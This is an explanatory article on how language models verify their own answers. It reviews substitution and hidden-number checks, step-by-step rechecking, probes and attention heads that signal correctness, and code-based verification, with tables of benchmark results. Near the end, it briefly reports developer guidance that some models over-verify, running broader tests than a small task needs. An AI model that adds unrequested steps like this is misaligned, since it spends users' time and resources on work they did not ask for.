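When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models switched to the new answer but often still accepted the old one too. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. More reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve their overall ability to judge facts.

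### Making the same mistake twice

Many tasks have clear conditions but no single right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy or closely resemble a published question. Three language models judged the questions, and they agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

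Only 59 of the first 256 questions (23%) were valid. The researchers told each model which of its questions had failed, asked it to explain the failures and write itself advice, and let it try again. The average share of valid questions rose to 44%. But a retry without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, so much of the gain may have come from having another attempt.

Of the retries that failed again, 85.4% failed for the same kind of reason as before. Some kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a rate of 74.7%, so the real excess is about 11 points. Because the models had already been told which questions they had failed, the experiment shows more about repairing errors than about detecting them.

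The five reasoning models improved no more than the three others, with both groups gaining about 22 points when calculated from the published averages. The paper reports a small disadvantage for reasoning models, but the gains it gives for that comparison (3.6 and 11.1 points) are inconsistent with the overall gain of 21 points.

In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day. In its reasoning, it wrongly stated that the puzzle wasn't part of the test. After the puzzle was rejected, it defended its choice and submitted the same puzzle again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked, so o4-mini could probably have caught the mistake by listing them and checking whether its puzzle was among them.

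## What happens inside a model when it checks a result?

When a model calls an answer "correct," it may have redone the arithmetic or only detected that two numbers match. The verdict is the same either way, so researchers look for the difference in the model's activations. Outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models, and most of their work covers small ones.

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which changes the activations from the layer below and passes them up. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head divides its attention among those tokens and takes the most information from the ones that get the largest shares.

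The order of the layers matters for checking. If a model works out a sum in layer 22, layer 12 can't use the result. Earlier layers can use it only after the model writes it down, because the written number then enters at the first layer like any other text.

Researchers use activation patching to test whether an attention head or another component affects the output. They run the model on one text and save the component's activations. Then they run it on a second text that normally leads to a different output, but replace the component's activations with the saved ones. If the output shifts towards the first text's output, the component helps cause the difference between the two outputs.

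### Comparing numbers without redoing the sum

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used an approximation of this method to study how four small models judge one-line sums. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution states the sum, 5 + 8 = 13, and then the answer, 13 apples. The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, the answer or both, then had the model complete "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

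The researchers gave credit only when a model rejected the faulty solution and also accepted the correct version, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Wrong sum only | Wrong answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
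| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The last column covers solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," where the same wrong number appears twice. The models usually failed to tell these solutions from correct ones, yet all four always gave the right sum when they had to complete the equation themselves.

Bertolazzi and colleagues trace the failure to what they call consistency heads, which sit in the lower and middle layers and compare the stated numbers. One of them is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers and processes numbers one digit at a time. When the solution gives 16 in one place and 13 in the other, this head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. When both numbers are 16 or both are 13, it links both pairs of digits.

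The researchers then patched six such heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. While the model read a solution with 16 in both places, they gave these heads the attention patterns from a solution in which only the sum was wrong. The model then detected many more of the matching errors. But they also multiplied the patterns by about three, so the experiment shows that these heads can change the verdict, not how much they affect it at normal strength.

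The researchers trained linear probes to find where the models compute the sum. These are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from the activations at a given layer. The probes predicted the correct sum reliably only in the higher layers, after the comparison had taken place. Phi-3-Mini, which did best on matching errors, also had some information about the sum in its middle layers. But so did Qwen-2.5-Math, which did worst, so how early the sum appears may not explain all the differences between models.

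In the most direct test, the researchers gave the lower layers the missing information by adding Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activations from layer 22, where the correct sum was available, to layer 1. Accuracy on matching errors improved by "around 81%", presumably meaning percentage points, since the researchers describe the gap as effectively closed. Accuracy on solutions where only the sum was wrong didn't fall much. Llama improved only modestly with the same kind of change.

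This is good causal evidence for why small models miss such errors when they must judge immediately. It applies less well to a model that can write before it judges. Such a model could write "5 + 8 = 13" first, and its lower layers would then have a 13 to compare with the 16. The experiment also covers only single-digit addition, so it doesn't show how a large model checks a long calculation.

### Comparing a result with a target

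In the apple problem, the models compared two parts of the solution. The number game Countdown allows a better comparison because the problem states the target. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on this game by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the required format.

The training made the model's output very regular. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried one combination after another and labelled each "(not 28)" until it reached 40 × 14 / 20, which it labelled "(this works)". The output was regular, so the researchers could examine the model's activations just before it wrote "not" or "this".

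A linear probe could usually tell the two cases apart with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. It also gave the researchers one direction in the activations for success and another for failure. By adding one of these directions to the activations, they could make the model accept a wrong combination or reject a right one, though they give only selected examples.

Lee and colleagues next looked for the components that produce the verdict. In the later layers, they found some that made words such as "success" and "correct" more likely, and others that did the same for words such as "failed", often in Chinese. Switching off the success components made the model less likely to write "this", but it usually still did.

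The attention heads had a much larger effect. When the model reached a correct combination, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Switching off all 33 almost always stopped the model from recognising a solution, and so did switching off just three of them, all in layer 17. The model would find the correct combination, label it as wrong and carry on searching. The success components in later layers also became much less active, which suggests that these heads normally activate them.

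This comparison is close to a substitution check, but it uses the result the model has already written, so it can't catch an arithmetic error.

Lee and colleagues found similar heads in Qwen2.5-3B before reinforcement learning. Switching them off nearly always disrupted the model's checks too, but the three heads from layer 17 mattered less. The researchers suggest that the training strengthened an existing mechanism. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that a Qwen model of this size checked its results before any such training.

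In a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, disrupting the check required turning off many more attention heads (351 of 1,920). Even then, the model often rejected a correct combination at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it, so it may have had other ways to check. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism even in the small model, where turning off other sets of heads could also disable checking. They also point out that many tasks have no target to compare a result with, so a model has to rely on its general knowledge.

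### Reading correctness from activations

Researchers can also use a probe to look for signs that an answer is right without identifying the components that produce those signs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with six reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split each trace into passages that ended in a candidate answer, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark each answer right or wrong, and trained a small classifier as the probe on the activations at the end of each passage.

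The classifier's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier scored above 0.7 for every model when tested on the same kind of problem it had learned from, and above 0.9 for one model on AIME. It transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but poorly to logic. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on the MATH dataset scored 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.63 on logic puzzles. The signal was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model related to that one.

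The researchers then used the classifier to decide when to stop the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning. Stopping at the first answer that scored above 0.85 cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A stricter threshold of 0.9 cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has information about correctness that it doesn't use efficiently. Because the method only stops the model early, the result doesn't show that the same information could help the model repair a wrong answer.

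A probe can score well just by recognising hard problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows this by splitting the score into two parts:

AUROC overall = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If a dataset has one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the score measures only how well the probe ranks different problems. If a probe detects only difficulty, its score within problems is exactly 0.5.

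Probes can score much higher overall than within individual problems. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. In a similar test, Bulut got 0.849 overall but 0.496 within problems, which is no better than guessing. Probes can even predict success before the model has written anything, when there is no answer to check. According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), such predictions became less accurate for GPT-OSS-20B as it used more reasoning effort, with the correlation falling from 0.58 to 0.40.

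Bulut read the activations at the start, while Zhang and colleagues read them at each candidate answer, so Bulut's result doesn't rule out the signal they found there. But Zhang and colleagues' scores pool answers to different problems, so some of that signal may come from differences in problem difficulty.

Other work suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. Activations from early in the reasoning added little to a prediction that already accounted for difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that an internal signal in Qwen 2.5 7B predicted better than the model's stated confidence whether it would catch its own errors.

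### Does the signal affect the answer?

A probe is a separate classifier that can extract information from a model's activations, but the model itself may not use that information. In the apple problem, the models accepted 16 even though the correct sum was present in their higher layers.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the signal could help a model get more answers right. The paper's probe scored 0.95 on Qwen2.5-3B. The model rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The evidence from comparing solutions to the same problem was thinner, with 13 to 24 usable problems for each of four ordinary models. In a reasoning model, the difference between right and wrong solutions disappeared.

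Using the signal brought little benefit. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-3B write 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one the probe rated best, accuracy was 62%. Taking the most common answer gave 75%, and for 88% of the problems at least one of the 12 solutions was correct. Shifting the activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Patching in activations from correct solutions often lowered accuracy a lot, in one case to zero.

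Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but their results support "diagnostic" better than "not causal". Mixing activations from two different solutions made the output incoherent, so the intervention may have failed because it damaged the model's other computations. Yang and Jia found that changing a similar signal determined whether Llama stopped after its answer. This shows that such signals can affect what a model does next, although producing a better solution is a harder test.

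Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that models sometimes seem to correct errors silently. They inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the traces of four reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In one example, the mistake led to a conclusion of $20 in the trace, but the model then gave the right answer, $18. On altered GSM8K problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did this in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected errors openly much more often.

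The models might have solved the problem again while writing the final answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question or made the models begin their answers with "Based on my thinking above", and silent recovery still occurred. But a trace can contain the numbers from the question, so hiding the question doesn't completely prevent a model from solving it again.

The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On the unaltered problems, the published figures imply that a wrong conclusion in the trace was followed by a right final answer in 0–11% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. These models would seldom make a mistake like the inserted 3 + 4 = 6 themselves, which probably makes it easier for them to correct.

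Phan and colleagues compared models' activations during correct final answers that followed corrupted reasoning traces with their activations during correct answers that followed sound traces. They call the average difference the critique vector. The words it promotes include "Nope" and "wrongly" in one model and "Wait" in another. The difference could reflect the corrupted text instead of the correction. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but only because the tasks had different formats. However, Phan and colleagues also found that activations differed between corrupted traces that ended in recovery and those that didn't, which is some evidence that the critique vector doesn't just reflect the corrupted text.

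Adding the critique vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on the GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to just above 50%. Adding the vector also helped models find errors in other people's solutions, though it sometimes led them to reject correct ones.

The benefit was much smaller on ordinary problems. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding the vector raised accuracy in 7 of 16 comparisons, made no difference in 7 and lowered it in 2. Phan and colleagues suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic mistakes helps little on AIME, where models often fail because they lack the knowledge they need.

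## Can a prompt make a model substitute its answer back?

A request such as "check your answer" doesn't specify a calculation. A model may respond by rereading its working or solving the problem again, but in early tests it mostly just declared the answer correct. In *SelfCheck*, Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to check solutions to 100 mathematics questions carefully, step by step. With right and wrong solutions weighted equally, its verdicts were correct 55.0% of the time, barely better than guessing, because it rarely reported an error.

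Asking a model to find mistakes has the opposite effect. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) told a later version of GPT-3.5 to "Review previous answer and find mistakes" and then revise its answer. Its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 75.1% on GSM8K and from 37.9% to 27.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Several research groups therefore wrote prompts that explicitly tell the model to substitute its answer back into the problem. They tested most of these prompts before 2025 on models that are now long out of date, so the early results are mainly of historical interest.

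### Hiding a number in the question

A teacher has 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15, so 5 × 12 − 15 = 45 remain. Suppose a model miscalculates 5 × 12 as 50 and answers 35. The obvious check is to ask whether 5 boxes of 12, less 15, leave 35 pencils, but this repeats the multiplication, and the model may make the same mistake.

Hiding one of the numbers avoids this. If 35 pencils remain and each box held x, there were 35 + 15 = 50 pencils before the teacher gave any away, so x is 50 ÷ 5 = 10. The question gives 12, so 35 is wrong. If 45 remain, the total was 60 and each box held 12, which matches the question. The check uses addition and division, while the solution used multiplication and subtraction.

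Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, turned this into a procedure. The model first solves the problem five times, which may produce several candidate answers. It then rewrites the question and each candidate as a statement, such as "35 pencils remain". Software replaces a number in the problem with X, adds the statement and asks the model for X. It does this for each number in turn and repeats the round ten times, because a single round often leaves candidates tied. The procedure selects the candidate for which the model recovers the hidden number exactly the most times. The pencil problem has three numbers, so each candidate could score up to 30.

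With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from 2022, the procedure raised accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. With its weaker predecessor, accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 13.9%. But the procedure chose among five answers, while the baseline had one attempt. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several sampled answers, reached 78.0% with code-davinci-002 without any check. Using hidden numbers to choose between the two most common answers added only 0.3 points.

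Weng and colleagues also looked at 601 GSM8K problems for which the model had produced both right and wrong candidates. Choosing by score gave the right answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice and 53.4% for a single attempt using the model's most likely tokens. The check therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not reliably.

### Combining the check with a vote

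Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, made two changes. They dropped the rewriting step, in which the model could introduce new mistakes, and instead added a fixed sentence to the question that supplies the candidate answer and asks for x. They also combined the results with the vote:

P(a) ∝ √(V(a) × B(a))

V(a) is the share of sampled solutions that give answer a. B(a) is that answer's share of all successful recoveries of hidden numbers. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

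Suppose six of ten solutions to the pencil problem give 35 and four give the correct answer, 45, so voting alone would pick 35. Suppose also that the model recovers a hidden number 18 times when it starts from 45 and 6 times, through its own mistakes, when it starts from 35. Each answer's score is the square root of its share of the solutions times its share of the 24 recoveries. This gives √(0.4 × 0.75) = 0.55 for 45 and √(0.6 × 0.25) = 0.39 for 35, so 45 has the higher score.

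The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One answer | 76.6% | 82.7% | 90.6% |
| Majority voting | 81.4% | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| Weng and colleagues' method | 75.8% | 83.2% | 90.7% |
| Hidden numbers, fixed sentence | 82.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| Hidden numbers and voting | 83.5% | 86.6% | 91.4% |

In this retest, the original method did worse than majority voting, though its inventors had found it slightly better. The version with the fixed sentence did better than voting, so the wording of the check seems to matter a good deal. The combined method's lead over voting shrank from 2.1 points with the oldest model to 0.3 with GPT-4, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

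Wrong answers sometimes passed the check too. The models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a right answer as from a wrong one, a much smaller difference than exact arithmetic would give.

No method of this kind can choose an answer the model never produced. In one comparison with GPT-3.5, majority voting failed on 505 problems, and in 211 of those none of the sampled solutions was right. In the other 294, the right answer was among the samples but was not chosen. The combined method reduced the number of such failures to 240.

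### Rejecting an answer and trying again

ProCo, Wu and colleagues' method, starts from a single answer. It hides one number in the problem, called the key condition, and asks the model to recover it using the answer. If the model succeeds, ProCo keeps the answer. If not, ProCo adds the answer to a list and has the model solve the problem again, with a note that the correct answer is probably not on that list. The process stops after three rounds, or earlier if the model gives the same answer twice in a row.

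In the pencil problem, the model would answer 35, work back to 10 pencils per box and reject 35. If it then answered 45, it would work back to 12 and stop.

ProCo raised the accuracy of the later GPT-3.5 from 78.6% to 87.1% on GSM8K and from 37.9% to 41.5% on MATH. On GSM8K, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.6% with ProCo but fell to 91.5% when asked to find mistakes. The largest gain was on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, where GPT-3.5 rose from 51.3% to 65.2%, probably in part because it could rule out some of the answer choices.

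ProCo's main advantage over the plain request to find mistakes was that it spoiled fewer right answers. On GSM8K, ProCo turned 8.2% of GPT-3.5's answers from wrong to right and 2.5% from right to wrong. The plain request corrected almost as many (7.6%) but spoiled 9.1%. If these are shares of all answers, ProCo corrected about 38% of the wrong answers and spoiled 3% of the right ones, while the plain request corrected about 36% and spoiled 12%. At those rates, the plain request helps only a model that starts below about 75% accuracy, and ProCo helps one that starts below about 92%. These estimates are rough because the published shares imply a smaller gain for ProCo than its accuracy figures show.

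Wu and colleagues also used the method on questions of fact. When asked who plays Skylar in a television series, the model named Paris Berelc. They then hid "Skylar" and asked the model which character Berelc plays. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, GPT-3.5's score rose from 40.3% to 48.0%. The method works only if the model can also recall the fact in the other direction, in this case from actor to character.

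### What a hidden number can't reveal

Suppose the model misreads the pencil problem and thinks someone gave the teacher 15 more pencils. It answers 5 × 12 + 15 = 75. If it makes the same mistake during the check, it works out that the boxes held 75 − 15 = 60 pencils, or 12 each, and accepts 75. Hiding the 5 or the 15 instead doesn't help, because the model would recover those numbers too if it misread the problem the same way.

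An overlooked condition is easier to catch if the check hides the right number. Say the question adds that 3 of the remaining pencils are broken and asks how many usable ones are left. A model that ignores this still answers 45. If the check hides the box size and the model ignores the broken pencils again, it gets the original 12 and the wrong answer passes. Hiding the 3 exposes the error, because 45 usable pencils would mean that none were broken. This is a good reason to hide each number in turn, which worked better than hiding just one in most of Weng and colleagues' experiments.

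A correct answer can also fail the check when the question includes a detail that doesn't affect the answer. If the question says each pencil cost 20 cents, nobody can work out that price from the number of pencils left. Miao and colleagues criticise the original method for assuming that a model can recover every piece of information in the question from a correct answer. Rounding causes the same problem. If the question asks how many full packs of ten the teacher can make from the remaining pencils, the answer is 4, but boxes of 11 would also give 4, so the model can't tell which box size the question gave.

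Jiang, Shi and colleagues point out that an irrelevant number does little harm when the method compares candidate answers, since the model can't recover that number from any of them. ProCo judges one answer at a time, so an irrelevant number could make it reject a correct answer. To avoid this, ProCo takes the number from the sentence closest in meaning to the final question.

### Redoing each step instead

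SelfCheck, Miao and colleagues' method, checks each step of the solution rather than working back from the answer. It uses four separate queries for each step. The model first states what the step is meant to achieve, then picks out the earlier information that the step needs. It then redoes the step from that information, without seeing the original, and finally compares the two results.

For the faulty step 5 × 12 = 50, the stated aim would be to find the total number of pencils. The model would get 60, and the mismatch would show where the solution went wrong. But the aim comes from the solution itself. If the solution misreads the problem and adds 15 pencils, the aim may well be "add the 15 pencils", and the new version will repeat the mistake.

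When GPT-3.5 checked whole solutions to 100 questions, its accuracy was 55.0%. Accuracy rose to 63.1% when it looked for errors in each step, with the relevant information already picked out, and to 66.7% with SelfCheck, which also has the model redo the steps. So most of the improvement came from breaking up the task, and a smaller part from redoing the steps.

Miao and colleagues also used the results to weight votes between two solutions to each problem. On MathQA, a multiple-choice set, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 64.6%. On GSM8K, GPT-4 gained nothing from checking its own solutions (87.1% before and 86.9% after), but reached 88.1% when the weaker GPT-3.5 checked them. The researchers suggest that two different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues' later findings across model families agree with this.

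### Checking a made-up answer first

These methods check an answer after the model has produced it. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) instead gives the model a possible answer and asks it to check that answer before solving the problem. The supplied answer can be arbitrary, and Wu and Yao always used 1 for mathematics. They also ended the prompt with "If the answer 1 is correct," as the start of the reply, which pushes the model to begin by substituting 1 into the problem.

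For the pencils, the model might write that if 1 remained, the teacher must have started with 1 + 15 = 16, but five boxes of 12 hold 60. It then solves the problem having already written down the total and how the 15 relates to it. But it hasn't checked its own answer, and if it miscalculates 60 − 15 as 35, nothing in the prompt makes it substitute 35 back into the problem.

Wu and Yao treat a problem as a set of conditions and make three assumptions:

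- A model solving a problem in the ordinary way takes account of only some of the conditions.
- Checking an answer is easier for a model than finding one, and checking a wrong answer brings out a condition that the model would otherwise have missed.
- Once that condition is in the text, the model's later reasoning respects it.

If S* is the set of right answers, S_CoT the set of answers the model might give after ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and S_VF the set it might give after checking first, the assumptions lead to

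S* ⊆ S_VF ⊆ S_CoT

Here ⊆ means "is contained in". From this Wu and Yao conclude that checking first makes a right answer at least as likely.

That last step needs a further assumption. The theorem holds only if the check removes wrong answers without making the remaining wrong ones more likely relative to the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 45, in 60 of 100 attempts, 35 in 30 and 75 in 10, and that a prompt to check first rules out 35. If those 30 attempts divide between 45 and 75 in the same proportions as before, 45 rises to about 86%. But the prompt could also make the misreading behind 75 more common, so that the model gives 45 and 75 equally often. Accuracy would then fall to 50%, even though the model has fewer possible answers.

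The second assumption is also doubtful as a general claim. Wu and Yao support it partly by noting that most people believe P and NP differ, but that doesn't show that a language model checks answers well. GPT-4 rejected almost every correct graph colouring that Stechly and colleagues gave it. But rejecting 1 as the number of pencils is much easier than judging a plausible answer such as 35, so the method may work even with a poor checker.

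The third assumption sometimes fails in Wu and Yao's own examples. In a problem about renovating a house, a model correctly rejected 1 as the answer, but then took "increased the value by 150%" to mean that the new value was 150% of the old one, and got the profit wrong. Wu and Yao found a fair number of problems that a model solved with the ordinary prompt but not after checking first, especially with models of 3 or 8 billion parameters. They therefore describe the benefit as an average, not a guarantee for each problem.

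The average gains were large for such a small change. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 84.2% to 88.6% on GSM8K and from 45.6% to 52.6% on MATH500. Qwen2.5-14B's scores on the same benchmarks rose from 90.9% to 95.8% and from 75.6% to 78.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, where models often fail because they lack knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gained one point, or two questions out of 198. Across the models, replies were on average 46% longer on GSM8K, 37% longer on MATH500 and 22% longer on GPQA-Diamond.

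Supplying 2025 instead of 1 made little difference, which suggests that the benefit comes from writing about the conditions rather than from the particular guess. But Wu and Yao compared these prompts only with an ordinary request to think step by step. A prompt to restate every condition before solving might work just as well, and testing that prompt would show whether the substitution matters.

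The researchers also gave models their own earlier answers to check without the reasoning behind them, which is closer to a real substitution check. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1% at the first attempt and 90.2% after checking its first program. When the prompt also included its earlier reasoning, it reached 85.9%. At least one of two independent attempts succeeded on 84.8% of the problems. Checking therefore helped more than a second try, and it worked better when the prompt left out the earlier reasoning.

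### Reminders at the end of a task

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, often load written instructions known as skills. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) includes a mathematics skill that tells the model to substitute its answer into each constraint before finalising it, and to recompute if any constraint fails. In the skill's worked example, √(x + 6) = x, substitution rules out −2.

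The researchers compared two ways of using their skills with Qwen2.5-7B. One put the skills' text in the prompt, and the other used small programs that monitor what the agent is about to do. For example, a program can call for verification before the agent gives a final answer.

On three sets of mathematics problems, the model averaged 29.1% by itself and 34.2% as a multi-step agent without skills. The average was 32.8% with the skills as text alone and 35.9% when the agent had the programs. In the Game of 24, the agent scored 46% both with the programs and without any skills, while the text-only version scored 41%.

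Liu and colleagues observe that models often ignore written skills, which would explain why the text had so little effect. But the mathematics library also contains about ten other skills, for problems such as sign errors and missing cases, so the results don't show the effect of the instruction to substitute on its own. Two of the three problem sets are also small, so a difference of a few points on them may come from one or two problems.

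### Asking models that already think

If a model already checks its work in a hidden trace, asking it to check may add little. Wu and Yao tested their prompt on such models and report gains with hardly any extra tokens. With the prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.9% on GPQA-Diamond and made about 30% fewer errors than without it, or roughly 10 wrong answers instead of 14. A difference of four questions could easily be chance.

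Model developers' advice has shifted towards limiting checks. OpenAI notes in *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, that GPT-6 Astra tends to test its code thoroughly and may run broader tests than a small task needs. It suggests telling the model to repeat or extend tests only if a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies it. It also warns that the model can be sensitive to instructions in skill files, so an old reminder to verify everything could have more effect than its author intended.

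Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists over-verification as a topic in its separate guide to Claude Opus 5. For the earlier Opus 4.6, it recommends toning down prompts that urge the model to be thorough. Thinking is always on in several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5, though they can still answer easy questions directly. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding tool, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. That suggests newer models need fewer instructions in general, but not that reminders to check answers were among the useless ones.

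The advice still allows some requests to check. For long tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Prompting Guide* (2026) recommends setting up a regular method of checking and having separate copies of the model compare the work with the specification. These copies start without the original reasoning, much as in Wu and Yao's programming experiment. An unofficial digest, neptune-prompts.vercel.app's *Guide + templates for o1/o3/Claude thinking/Gemini*, suggests asking Claude to verify its answer against specific test criteria before it finishes.

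For the pencil problem, a specific request could be "Assume your answer is right, work out how many pencils each box held, and compare that with 12." A model that follows this request can't confirm its answer just by repeating 5 × 12 = 50.

Explicit requests probably matter most when thinking is off. GPT-5.4's reasoning effort defaults to "none" in the API, and for that setting OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends encouraging the model to think or outline its steps before answering. OpenAI gave similar advice for GPT-5.1, as The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports. The advice fits Tsui's finding that adding "Wait" to a reply helped a model about as much as turning on its thinking mode. Where thinking is available, developers can also raise the effort setting, and for GPT-5.6 OpenAI advises using the higher settings when they measurably improve quality. More effort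 gives the model room for checks but, unlike a specific request, doesn't determine which checks it makes.

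## What changes when software carries out the check?

A model that substitutes its answer back into the problem can still get the arithmetic wrong. It can avoid this by writing the check as a short program for a computer to run. The model still has to turn the problem into a test, but the computer carries it out exactly.

Suppose a rectangular garden is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. How wide is it? A program can test a candidate width, w, against the range of possible widths and the equation for the area:

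```
function check(w):
    return w > 0 and w * (w + 3) == 40
```

The correct answer, 5, passes because 5 × 8 = 40. The equation also holds for −8, since −8 × −5 = 40, but the program rejects −8 because a width can't be negative.

Now suppose the model mixes up the two sides, treats w as the length, and writes the equation as `w * (w - 3) == 40`. The program then accepts 8, because 8 × 5 = 40, and rejects 5. Running the program again doesn't help, because the error is in the equation. If the model mixed up the sides in the same way while solving the problem, it will have answered 8, and the check will confirm it.

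Software can also take over the final comparison, which GPT-4 sometimes got wrong in the Game of 24 even after calculating correctly.

### From a prompt to a checking program

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this idea in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*. They asked a version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python to solve each problem with code, and added a single sentence to the prompt, "please verify your answer using code interpreter". The check could come out as true, false or uncertain. If it was false, the model revised its solution and could check again.

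On the MATH competition problems, checking in code raised accuracy from 69.7% to 73.5%. When the researchers asked for a check in words instead, accuracy was 69.3%, slightly lower than with no check. Checking in code helped in all seven areas of mathematics, with gains ranging from 0.2 percentage points in pre-algebra to 8.4 in number theory. Geometry gained only 0.6 points, although the model was getting nearly half of those problems wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry often depends on diagrams.

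When the model marked an answer as true, the answer was right about 96% of the time. The researchers therefore took a vote among 16 solutions, giving the most weight to answers that had passed the check, and reached 84.3% accuracy. The paper's headline gain, from 53.9% to 84.3%, is measured against an older method without code, so only a small part of it comes from checking.

In this method, the model can see its solution when it writes the check. In *ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the checking program from the question alone, so that the solution can't influence it. The program starts from a candidate answer and works back to the numbers in the question. For example, one question asks for the original price of a book that cost $19.50 after a 25% discount. The program takes a candidate price, subtracts 25% and compares the result with $19.50.

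Another question is about a hiker on a 12-mile trail who covers 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second. How fast must she walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour overall? GPT-3.5 answered 4. The checking program calculated that the last 6 miles would take 1.5 hours at that speed, for a total of 3.5 hours and an average of about 3.4 miles per hour, so the answer failed the check. The model's first revision, 3, was also wrong. ProgCo then had the model compare the two attempts, list what to watch for and solve the problem again, and it gave the correct answer, 6.

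ProgCo also lets the model revise its checking program, since the program may be wrong. In the hiking example, the revision made the program worse. The original allowed a difference of 0.01 between the calculated and required speeds, but the model removed this allowance, with the explanation that the two should match exactly. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately (in Python, 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't exactly equal 0.3), so an exact comparison can reject a right answer.

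In ProgCo's basic form, the model works through the program line by line in text instead of running it on a computer. This lets it handle vague instructions such as "is this structured as a letter?", but it can also miscalculate. With up to three rounds of correction, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.8% on GSM8K and from 36.2% to 44.2% on a sample of 500 MATH problems. GPT-4o, which started higher, gained 0.7 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on the MATH sample.

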